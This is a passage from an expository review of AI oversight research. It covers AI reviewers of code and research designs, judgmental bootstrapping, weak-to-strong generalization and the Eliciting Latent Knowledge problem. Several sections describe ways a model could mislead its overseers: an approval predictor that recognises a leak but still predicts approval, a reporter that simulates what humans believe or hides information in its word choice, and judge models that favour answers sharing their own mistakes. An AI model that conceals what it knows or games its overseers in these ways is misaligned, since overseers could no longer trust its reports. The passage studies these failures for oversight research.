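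Missing local knowledge matters even more for agent instruction files. These are text files, such as AGENTS.md, that tell an AI agent how to work in a software project, including which commands to run and which files to leave alone. Ordinary software tests cannot show whether an instruction is necessary or up to date, so projects depend on review. Yang and colleagues examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files, and only 27.6% had received a comment evaluating the change to the instructions.

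They then tested how many of the human reviewers' concerns AI tools would raise. Two people checked each concern against the project's files, the discussion and what the author did next, and dropped the ones that proved false. Three tools reviewed the same changes with access to the full project as it stood at the time. Of 1,912 human concerns, OpenCode running DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised 3.9%, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 raised 3.2% and Codex running GPT-5.5 raised 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%. The counts for some of the types of concern were:

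| What the human reviewer objected to | Concerns | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A statement about the project is wrong | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| The content is too trivial to include | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A command or link will not work | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| The rule should not exist | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The content is out of date | 69 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
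| The file refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tools did slightly better on commands that would fail and outdated content, which they could check against the project's files, but they missed almost all of these problems too. In one case, a human reviewer noticed that an instruction file mentioned an old directory that did not exist. OpenCode listed the folder structure as one of the file's strengths.

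The scoring behind these percentages was strict. A tool got credit only if a passage in its review raised the same concern in the same direction. Some of the reviews were also very short, with 32% of Codex's under 600 characters. The study compared the tools with the people who originally reviewed each change and did not test a second group of people. On the papers from *Nature* and related journals, one human raised only about a quarter of another's points, so a new human reviewer of the instruction files might also have missed most of the concerns. The matching rules and the material are different, but a quarter is still far more than 3.9%.

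The missed concerns were often useful. Where the outcome was known, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed, compared with 55% of those that a tool caught. Yang and colleagues warn that their method partly accounts for the 71%, because the people who validated the concerns treated an author's later change as evidence that a concern was sound.

The contrast between the two studies suggests that people may judge what matters better than models when the judgment depends on unwritten knowledge, but not in general. On the scientific papers, experts considered the AI reviewers' correct criticisms important more often than the top-rated human's. Deciding what matters in a paper draws on general scientific knowledge, and the evidence is usually in the files, whereas a rule's value to a particular project may depend on the maintainers' unwritten plans and experience.

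Models can misjudge how much a flaw matters even when all the evidence is in the text. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested this with 1,858 pairs of research designs. They had a language model write out the design of one experiment from each of a set of well-rated papers from major machine-learning conferences. The model then introduced a single flaw into each design with an edit that changed a median of 2.0% of the text. The most common type of flaw, found in about a fifth of the pairs, made the experiment vary a second factor along with the one under study, so nobody could tell which had caused the result. Data leakage, the flaw in the leaking pipeline, accounted for 2.8% of the pairs.

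Ebadian and colleagues asked models to pick the sounder of two designs and showed them each pair twice, once in each order. A model that guessed would be right both times for 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9%, and Claude Fable 5 did about as well when Opus 5's answers replaced those that Fable 5 declined to give. Order had a large effect on some models. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each answer was counted separately, but it was right both times for only 43% of pairs.

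Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that several models found easy, so accuracy on an ordinary set of flaws would probably be higher. They estimated that 86% of the remaining pairs contained a real and consequential flaw, based on a sample checked by people with graduate training in machine learning. A judge that got all of those right, and for each of the others picked a design at random and stuck with it, would score about 93%. Doubtful pairs therefore explain only part of Opus 5's errors.

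The models' written reasoning explains some of the other misses. The models often described the flaw correctly and then excused it. One preferred a design in which information about the right answers leaked into the experiment, because that design disclosed the leak while the original left the procedure unspecified. Another favoured a flawed design because it followed common practice. Human reviewers may well make the same mistakes, but this study did not test them unaided. The people who checked the sample saw the differences highlighted and knew that somebody had altered one of the designs.

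Ebadian and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 896 harder pairs of designs. Both models did better when told that one of the two designs contained a flaw, and better still when told what type of flaw it was. A developer who uses such a model as a reviewer, or as a critic that helps a human reviewer, would therefore do better to ask it for specific defects than for an overall opinion. For a new artifact, however, the developer does not know which type of flaw to name.

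### When an expert's verdict counts as the truth

Most of these studies rely on human opinion to decide what counts as a flaw. In the study of papers from *Nature* and related journals, a criticism counted as correct if a scientist in the right subfield said it was. If an AI reviewer reported a real flaw that the scientist failed to recognise, that would count as the AI reviewer's mistake. The scores for instruction files depend even more on human judgment, because the list of concerns contains only those that human reviewers had already noticed. A tool would get no credit for finding a real problem that they had missed.

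Whether a reviewer is right can also depend on the date. In one pull request, a human reviewer confirmed that Java 21 was the current long-term-support version of Java. Reviews by Codex and Claude Code both gave Java 25 as the latest, which Yang and colleagues counted as an invented fact. But Java 25 became a long-term-support version in September 2025. If the pull request was older than that, the error was applying newer information to an older file.

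For some questions, expert opinion is the only evidence researchers have. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so there were no results to compare. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

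Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues studied recordings of the discussions to find out why they disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal. Different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave explained 23%, and different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality explained 21%. Careful rereading removes the first kind of disagreement, but resolving the second might need an experiment, and the third has no factual answer.

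To get a more reliable test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores agreed with it an estimated 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs in which a single other researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time and the weakest about 41%, while guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty at around 10 percentage points either way, so most of the models' scores are consistent with guessing.

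The models had difficulty partly because they often judged a proposal by how closely it answered its research question, even though they and the researchers had instructions not to focus on this. On 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues removed the question. On 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy.

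*TASTE* measures only how well a model predicts researchers' opinions of a proposal. Predicting what would happen if somebody carried out the proposal is a separate skill, so a model that disagrees with researchers could still be right about the results.

### How AI reviewers differ from approval predictors

None of the models in these studies is strictly an approval predictor, meaning a model that learns only from reviewers' verdicts. Developers train general models on enormous amounts of text and code, and often reward them for correct answers and working programs. Such a model can detect flaws that the reviewers of a particular artifact would miss. The AI reviewer that found the weakness in the simulation code did not need past verdicts on similar papers, so its success is weak evidence of how well a model trained only on verdicts could ever do.

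The failures are also weak evidence about that ceiling. *Tampered ML* asked for the sounder design. If most reviewers favour the flawed design because it looks detailed and conventional, an accurate approval predictor would score it higher, and a model that reliably picks the sounder design could predict reviewers' judgements poorly.

*TASTE* comes closest to testing approval prediction, because the correct answer is a researcher's preference. Baig and colleagues also gave the models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, which improved some models and made others worse. Models given examples often relied on simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A developer would train a predictor on many more examples than the few in these prompts. Thousands of verdicts might produce better results, but they might also teach the model to apply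 the same simple rules more accurately.

A screen also usually has to score one artifact at a time, without a sound version for comparison, a disadvantage that most of these tests leave out. Ebadian and colleagues tested this by having models rate each design separately from 0 to 100. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it was given the two designs together. The best, Opus 5, rated the sounder design higher in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Real artifacts may be harder still to judge, since they can have several interacting flaws, and some choices can be settled only by running the experiment.

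## When an imitator outperforms the people it imitates

An approval predictor is trained to match reviewers' verdicts, but it won't necessarily repeat their mistakes. A model can learn only from people's decisions and still make fewer mistakes than they do. Psychologists demonstrated this more than fifty years ago, and machine-learning researchers have since found several other ways it can happen.

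### Models of judges in psychology

Judgmental bootstrapping means replacing a person's judgments with the output of a simple model fitted to those judgments rather than to the right answers. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced the ratings. He then compared the ratings and the weighted sums with each patient's diagnosis, which was either psychotic or neurotic.

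The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical model reached 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

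Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may give the same scores a different rating on another day, whereas a weighted sum always gives the same answer. An equation from earlier research on judgment makes this precise. Leaving aside a small term for knowledge that a weighted sum cannot capture:

accuracy of the judge = match × predictability × consistency

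accuracy of the model = match × predictability

Match is how closely the judge's weights agree in effect with the best possible weights. Predictability is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and consistency is how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own weights. For the typical psychologist, the product was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the extra knowledge added about 0.04, for a total of about 0.28. The model applied the judge's weights consistently and reached 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31.

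A model of a judge does not correct the weight the judge gives each score. Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which raised the correlation with the diagnoses to 0.35. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so a model of the averaged ratings did slightly worse, at 0.33. A weighted sum of the scores fitted to the diagnoses reached 0.46. As a group, then, the psychologists gave some of the scores the wrong weight, and neither averaging nor modelling corrected this. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about a piece of information, a model of them will contain the same error.

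Later research found larger gains. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The average correlation with the right answer was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of them. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also found that models did better than judges overall, especially when the right answer was an objective outcome such as a bankruptcy. The results varied a good deal, and in one case, where five students estimated IQ scores from inkblot tests, models of the students did worse than the students by 0.19.

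Some of the gain may have little to do with the judge. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even weighted sums with random weights are superior to real judges. In the tasks he discusses, researchers had already picked out relevant scores and coded them so that each rose or fell steadily with the outcome. An approval predictor that reads raw code and datasets lacks this considerable advantage. A large neural network is also flexible enough to learn a reviewer's odd habits, which a weighted sum of 11 numbers mostly cannot represent. Only the removal of inconsistency carries over. If a reviewer approves a certain kind of artifact on good days and rejects it on bad ones, the predictor learns the average.

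### Three ways to surpass a group of experts

A model that learns from many people has more ways to improve on them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use "transcendence" for cases where a model outperforms every expert whose data it learned from. They describe three ways this can happen, each of which requires the data to have a different property.

An imitator can outperform experts by averaging out their errors, if different experts make different errors. Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. With 100 experts who each had 80% of the facts wrong, a small language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Because the errors were random, about 20 experts gave the right answer to any question, while the other 80 scattered their answers over many wrong ones.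 The right answer was therefore usually the most common.

Averaging helps much less with approval than with questions that have many possible answers, where people who are wrong can give different wrong answers. A reviewer can only approve or reject, so if 80% of reviewers are wrong about an artifact, they all give the same wrong verdict and outvote the rest.

An earlier experiment with chess showed the same effect in human data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in games between players below a certain rating on a public chess website. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Weak players blunder at different moments, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move a particular player would make. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. A third model,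 trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players, which Zhang and colleagues link to less diversity in its data.

The improvement appeared only when the model nearly always chose the move it assigned the highest probability. When it picked moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities, it played no better than the players it imitated. Zhang and colleagues proved that such sampling cannot beat the best expert if every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example, because a perfect imitator's result is then the average of the experts' results.

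The same distinction applies to an approval predictor. Suppose it gives an artifact a 70% chance of approval. A developer who approved such artifacts at random 70% of the time would be as accurate as a randomly chosen reviewer. Approving everything above 50% amounts to a majority vote, and a stricter threshold, such as the 0.9 cut-off in the earlier example, lets a minority of reviewers block an artifact.

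An imitator can also outperform experts by relying on whichever one knows the subject. This requires experts to say more about the topics they understand than about those they get wrong, but it doesn't require their errors to be independent. In the made-up world, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert correct knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model still reached high accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas.

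Code review meets this condition to the extent that projects send each change to someone who knows that part of the program. A predictor will mostly learn the standards of data contamination specialists for pipelines that gather training data if those specialists review most of them. If the reviews go to whoever is free, the predictor will learn the standards of people who are reassured by seeing a deletion step. A developer can reduce this problem by recording who gave each verdict and asking the model to predict the specialist's verdict.

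Finally, a model can combine facts even when no single expert knows all of them. One person might know which country a composer was born in, and another might know that country's capital. A model that learned from both could name the capital of the composer's birth country even if neither person could. This requires that the facts fit together in a way the model can learn, and that combining them is simpler for the model than memorising each answer separately.

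This route could help a model find a leak in a pipeline. One reviewer may know that a dataset contains reworded test problems but assume that the deletion step removes them. Another may know that the step removes only exact copies but have no reason to suspect that the dataset contains reworded ones. A model that learned both facts could recognise the leak. But each reviewer would approve the pipeline, so a model that accurately predicts their judgments would still predict approval.

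### The arithmetic of pooling verdicts

The benefit of pooling reviewers depends on how often each one notices the flaw and how many objections it takes to stop an artifact. The table shows how often different rules would stop an artifact, assuming that reviewers work independently and each wrongly objects to sound work 5% of the time.

| Rule for stopping an artifact | Flaw that 60% notice | Flaw that 20% notice | Sound work |
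|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| At least 6 of 11 object | 75% | 1% | Almost never |
| At least 1 of 10 objects | Over 99% | 89% | 40% |
| At least 2 of 10 object | Over 99% | 62% | 9% |
| At least 11 of 100 object | Over 99% | Over 99% | 1% |

A majority vote amplifies whatever most reviewers already do. It raises detection from 60% to 75% for the flaw that most of them notice, and lowers it from 20% to 1% for the flaw that most of them miss. If one objection is enough to reject the work, ten reviewers catch the harder flaw about 89% of the time, because the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. But they also reject about 40% of sound work, because the chance that none of them objects to it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

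With 100 reviewers, the developer no longer has to choose between these problems. About 20 of them object to an artifact with the harder flaw and about 5 to a sound one, so a cut-off of 11 objections separates the two almost perfectly. Nobody would pay for 100 reviews of every artifact, but in the best case an approval predictor can approximate them by combining single verdicts on many similar artifacts.

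The calculation depends heavily on independence. Consider three collections of flaws, in each of which the average reviewer notices 20%:

- Each reviewer has a separate 20% chance of noticing any flaw. Between them, ten reviewers notice 89%.
- For half of the flaws, each reviewer has a 40% chance. Nobody ever notices the other half. Ten reviewers notice just under 50%, and adding more cannot raise this above 50%.
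- All reviewers notice the same fifth of the flaws and miss the rest. Ten reviewers notice 20%, exactly as one does.

A developer who knew only the 20% average could not tell these cases apart. Even modest overlap in reviewers' errors greatly reduces the value of a large pool. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.2, averaging an unlimited number of reviewers removes no more random error than averaging five independent ones.

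The human reviewers of the scientific papers described earlier had few points in common, which suggests that a pool of reviewers would find many more flaws than one person. But comparing their reviews can't reveal flaws that nobody raised. Two reviewers could find completely different flaws and still both miss a third that everyone else in their field would also miss.

### Students that learn from weaker teachers

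The most serious challenge to the idea of an inherited ceiling comes from experiments with a single teacher, where there is no pool to average. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a weak language model on a task and used it to label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels alone, and it often did better than its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) recount in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a GPT-4-level student recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between itself and a GPT-2-level teacher. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, and they hope people could similarly supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

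Burns and colleagues suggested that the strong model already had the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and that the teacher's labels mainly showed it which task to do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training, and their teachers averaged 79.2%. After learning from the teachers' labels, the students reached 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for students that learned from correct labels. On questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it had not just copied its teacher.

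Several theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 explain why a student might not repeat its teacher's errors, using models simple enough to analyse exactly. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies teachers and students that fit weighted sums to data, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. If the teacher's penalty is too weak, the teacher picks up accidental patterns in its training examples. A student with a suitable penalty can reduce the effect of these patterns and make fewer errors. But if the teacher's penalty is already optimal or stronger, no student using the same kind of penalty can do better.

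Moniri and Hassani also describe two advantages a student may start with. Its penalty may suit the problem better than the teacher's, perhaps because of better earlier training. Or it may have learned the hard part of a task before training on the teacher's labels, so it can learn the easy part from those labels and keep what it already knew. The second advantage is closest to Burns and colleagues' explanation.

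A student can also improve on its teacher without any such advantage. Zeinalpour and Najafi gave teacher and student the same form of model and the same training method, with no penalty. The student did better only when the number of teacher-labelled examples was within a certain range, because with too few it learned too little about the task and with too many it also learned the teacher's errors. When the student's model was larger than the teacher's, how much of the teacher's error it filtered out depended on whichever was scarcer, examples or model size. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about students that stop training before they have learned the finer details of the teacher's noise.

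The improvement can be large under the right conditions. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analysed a simple neural network in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.1 would give a student error of 0.01. Under other conditions, they found smaller improvements or none.

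The most useful distinction in this research for an approval predictor is between two sources of error, variance and bias. Variance is error that would change if the teacher had learned from other examples, and bias is error that would remain. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that when most of a teacher's error is variance, it is always possible to train a student whose error falls faster than the teacher's as data and model size grow. Students can sometimes reduce bias too. Missing a hidden flaw resembles bias, because a new group of reviewers with the same training and the same files would also miss it.

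*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that language model students trained by weak teachers still perform persistently worse than models trained on correct labels. It also notes that confidently wrong labels do much more damage when new cases differ from the training examples. Work by AI agents may well differ from the human work in older review records, and reviewers were confident when they approved the leaking pipeline.

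### What happens when the student has enough data

The gain over a single teacher can also disappear. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the probabilities a teacher model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). A student that was larger than its teacher and trained on a moderate amount of data sometimes predicted real text better than the teacher. With more data, its error rose back to the teacher's level.

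Busbridge and colleagues point out that a larger student can represent everything its teacher does, and that it ends up matching the teacher if it sees the teacher's output on enough different text. They add that this does not explain why the student did better earlier. Zeinalpour and Najafi offer a theory that explains this, although they developed it for much simpler models.

The developer of an approval predictor wants it to predict reviewers' verdicts accurately, and will normally collect as many verdicts as possible. But the more closely the predictor matches the reviewers, the less often it can be right where they are consistently wrong. The developer could stop training early or use fewer verdicts, but would need to know the truth about some artifacts to find the best stopping point, because the predictor would keep getting better at predicting verdicts after it had lost its advantage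 over the reviewers.

Pooling still helps with more data, because the developer can apply a strict threshold to the predicted approval rate. But more data removes the extra gain from failing to learn some of the reviewers' shared errors.

Yue and Vance's experiments suggest that models learn consistent errors much more readily than scattered ones. A weak teacher's mistakes may follow no pattern that a student model can easily learn, so the student learns the true rule first. But reviewers' blind spots can be as simple as trusting any pipeline with a deletion step, and a model is more likely to learn errors that regular.

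### Similar models make similar mistakes

A developer might hope to escape human blind spots by pooling several AI models, either as reviewers whose verdicts supply the training data or as separate predictors. This would help most if the models made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured whether they do, using a score that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

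similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The score must correct for chance because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81%. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher scores mean their mistakes overlap. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for how confident each model was and whether two wrong models chose the same wrong answer.

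They applied it to 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Harder questions did not seem to explain this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. These models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is different from reviewing technical work, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. But in their study of scientific paper reviews, Kim and colleagues also found much more overlap between pairs of AI reviewers than between pairs of human ones.

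Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the right answers. All nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model scored only 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51%. A reviewer that shares a misconception with the agent whose work it reviews is likely to find that work convincing, and a predictor trained on the reviewer's verdicts will learn to expect its approval.

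Across Goel and colleagues' 12 pairs of models, weak-to-strong training also improved students most on the tasks where their mistakes differed most from their teacher's. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement was strong (−0.85) but weakened to −0.35 once the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. They could not change similarity on its own, so they could not show that it caused smaller gains.

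### Which ceiling the predictor inherits

The ceiling in the original objection could be set by one reviewer, by a pool of reviewers, or by the errors that all of them share. These ceilings can differ widely. For example, among 100 flawed artifacts, there might be 40 in which 60% of reviewers notice the flaw, 40 in which only 20% do, and 20 in which nobody does. Leaving aside objections made for mistaken reasons, one randomly chosen reviewer stops 32 of the 100 on average. A majority vote of 11 independent reviewers stops about 31, because it gains slightly fewer artifacts from the first group than it loses from the second.

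With a threshold of 0.9, a predictor that has learned the exact approval rates stops 80 flawed artifacts, much better than a typical reviewer and better than a vote among reviewers. It misses the 20 artifacts whose flaws nobody notices, because they score the same as sound work. A real predictor, with limited data, will stop fewer than 80.

Goldberg's psychologists show a similar limit in real judgments. Modelling the psychologists and pooling their judgments removed much of their inconsistency, but most of the remaining gap in accuracy came from errors they shared, and closing it required the actual diagnoses.

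This limit is not absolute, because of weak-to-strong generalization. A predictor built on a capable general model might mark down some artifacts whose flaws every reviewer missed, particularly if it was trained on few verdicts and the reviewers' mistakes follow no simple pattern. Developers should not count on this, because the effect shrinks as the predictor gets better at its task. They also could not confirm it from the verdicts, because each such case would count as a wrong prediction.

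## Whether a model that sees a flaw will report it

A model much more capable than its reviewers should notice flaws that they miss. For example, a model that has read widely about test contamination could well recognise the reworded problems in the leaking pipeline. Reviewers' blind spots may still limit the model, because recognising a flaw is a different task from predicting whether a reviewer will recognise it.

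Suppose the model has found the leak and 95% of reviewers approve the pipeline. Its expected penalty under the training formula is about 0.20 if it predicts a 95% chance of approval, and about 2.85 if it predicts 5% to warn about the leak. Training therefore teaches the model to predict approval even when it recognises the leak. Knowing more about flaws may make it better at predicting approval, because it can learn which ones people overlook.

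The model may therefore contain knowledge that its scores do not reveal, and a developer could try to reach it through a second output.

### The predictor and the reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its calculations but leaves out of its output.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's video so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best to them. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and make the camera show a false picture of it. The two videos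 look identical, so people judge them equally good. Yet to predict the false picture correctly, the predictor's computation must somehow take into account that the camera no longer shows the room.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple cases, where they are sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases they cannot follow.

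Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person would conclude, and gives that answer. People are right about the simple cases, so the two reporters agree on all of them. When a plan fools people, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

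To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues imagine that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at every point in space. The translator searches those points for the diamond and converts the result into one of the location values in the person's network. The simulator ignores those points and fills in the person's network from the video, as the person would.

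Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something. Roughly, they count a model as knowing a fact if some feature of its calculations reliably tracks that fact and thereby improves its predictions. They also limit the problem to plain questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether test problems got into the training data. Even a complete solution might therefore not help with fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

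### Why an approval predictor is a human simulator

An approval predictor is supposed to be a human simulator, which counts as a failure in the vault example. Christiano and colleagues point out that if people make any mistakes in the training answers, training favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes. A direct translator would therefore do worse than the simulator at predicting approval, since it would lose points on every hidden flaw.

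The standard test resembles the camera, and the leak resembles the false picture, so a developer who wants to know whether the pipeline is sound needs a separate reporter. Suppose a model learns to forecast test scores from a pipeline's code and datasets. It would have to pick up on the reworded problems in some way to forecast 52% for the leaking pipeline and less for similar pipelines without a leak. The developer then uses 1,000 simple pipelines that reviewers have checked to train a reporter to answer whether test problems got into the training data.

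If the reviewers' answers are all correct, the translator and the simulator both score 1,000 out of 1,000. On the leaking pipeline, the translator answers yes, but the simulator answers no, as a reviewer would. If ten of the training pipelines also contained reworded problems that reviewers had missed, the translator would score 990 and the simulator would still score 1,000.

### Attempts to train the direct translator

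Christiano and colleagues study training methods through a game in which one player proposes a method and the other tries to describe a possible situation where it would produce the human simulator. One such situation defeats the proposal, even if it is unlikely, because the researchers want methods that will still work for systems far more capable than people. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

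Some proposals are meant to improve the answers used in training. For example, a person could operate the vault herself, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. A reporter that copied an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. One that simulated an extremely thorough observer, who checks for every trick people know, would get them right but still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands.

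This proposal could greatly help the developer of an approval predictor, even though it fails in the worst case. A colleague could plant reworded test problems in sound pipelines and record where she put them. Her records would be correct even where reviewers' answers were wrong, and a reporter trained on enough of them might well catch the leaking pipeline. The method works for any flaw that people know how to plant.

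AI assistants could extend the range of flaws that people understand, perhaps with the help of debate. But acquiring knowledge by training a network may take far fewer resources than any process that also explains that knowledge to people. For instance, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can explain why they fold that way. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world gives the best predictions, but it might have no variable for a familiar concept such as "diamond".

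Other proposals accept that the two reporters give the same training answers, and add a penalty that should fall more heavily on the simulator. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to each:

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is very large and works in unfamiliar terms, translating it may be more complicated still |
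| Computation time | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Human reasoning about the training cases may be quick to imitate, while translation may involve a huge number of variables |
| Reliance on the predictor's last steps | The simulator needs the finished video, and the translator needs only the earlier steps about the diamond | Once a thief has secretly taken over the camera, it is clear what people will believe before it is clear whether he will steal the diamond |
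| Working with many different predictors | The translator fits the internal variables of one predictor, while the simulator can use any predictor's video | The simulator can check which predictor it is attached to and answer nonsense for all others |
| Inconsistent answers | The simulator's answer changes when the evidence changes, even if the facts do not | The simulator can learn to pass every consistency check that people can apply |

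A consistency check on the leaking pipeline could use two copies that differ only in one dataset's description, which mentions the reworded test problems in one copy but not the other. The leak is the same in both, so the translator gives the same answer twice, whereas a simple simulator reports the leak only where a reviewer could read about it. To pass such checks, the simulator would have to predict which comparisons people might make, and that could take more computation than answering truthfully. Christiano and colleagues think a simulator could probably do this in some situations, but they call their own argument "very far from watertight".

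In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outside proposals, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries and $274,000 in awards. The most common prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI system with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. The simulator's answers leave out much of what the predictor knows, so they should be less useful. But a reporter could encode the missing information in its choice of words or in arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot check.

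Another entry used the fact that a truthful answer should usually change only slightly when the world changes slightly. In a series of thefts, a thief might put a false picture in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The simulator reports every theft until that point, then abruptly reports that the diamond is safe. A penalty on abrupt changes would discourage this, but it requires a way to tell when two situations are similar. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" makes a nearly identical sentence describe a very different situation.

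No method in either document is certain to produce the translator. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

### Simulating a better reviewer

A developer who can only get a human simulator could ask it to simulate a better human. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They attached a description of the evaluator to each training example, and after training they gave the model a description of a better evaluator than any in the training data. For an approval predictor, the descriptions might include how much time each reviewer had and what she could see.

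In one experiment, a small language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward for agreeing with wrong answers varied, and a label indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the label indicated that the evaluator could not be swayed, the model trained with labels accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without them. But in three of the nine runs, the model kept its original habit of agreeing.

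The rewards make this experiment easier than the case of a hidden flaw. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator. For the stricter evaluators, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, and the model only had to extend a trend already in its training data. Records of a flaw that no reviewer has ever noticed contain no such trend. A label such as "a reviewer with unlimited time" might still help with flaws that slow reviewers catch more often than hurried reviewers do.

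### Correcting for what reviewers believe

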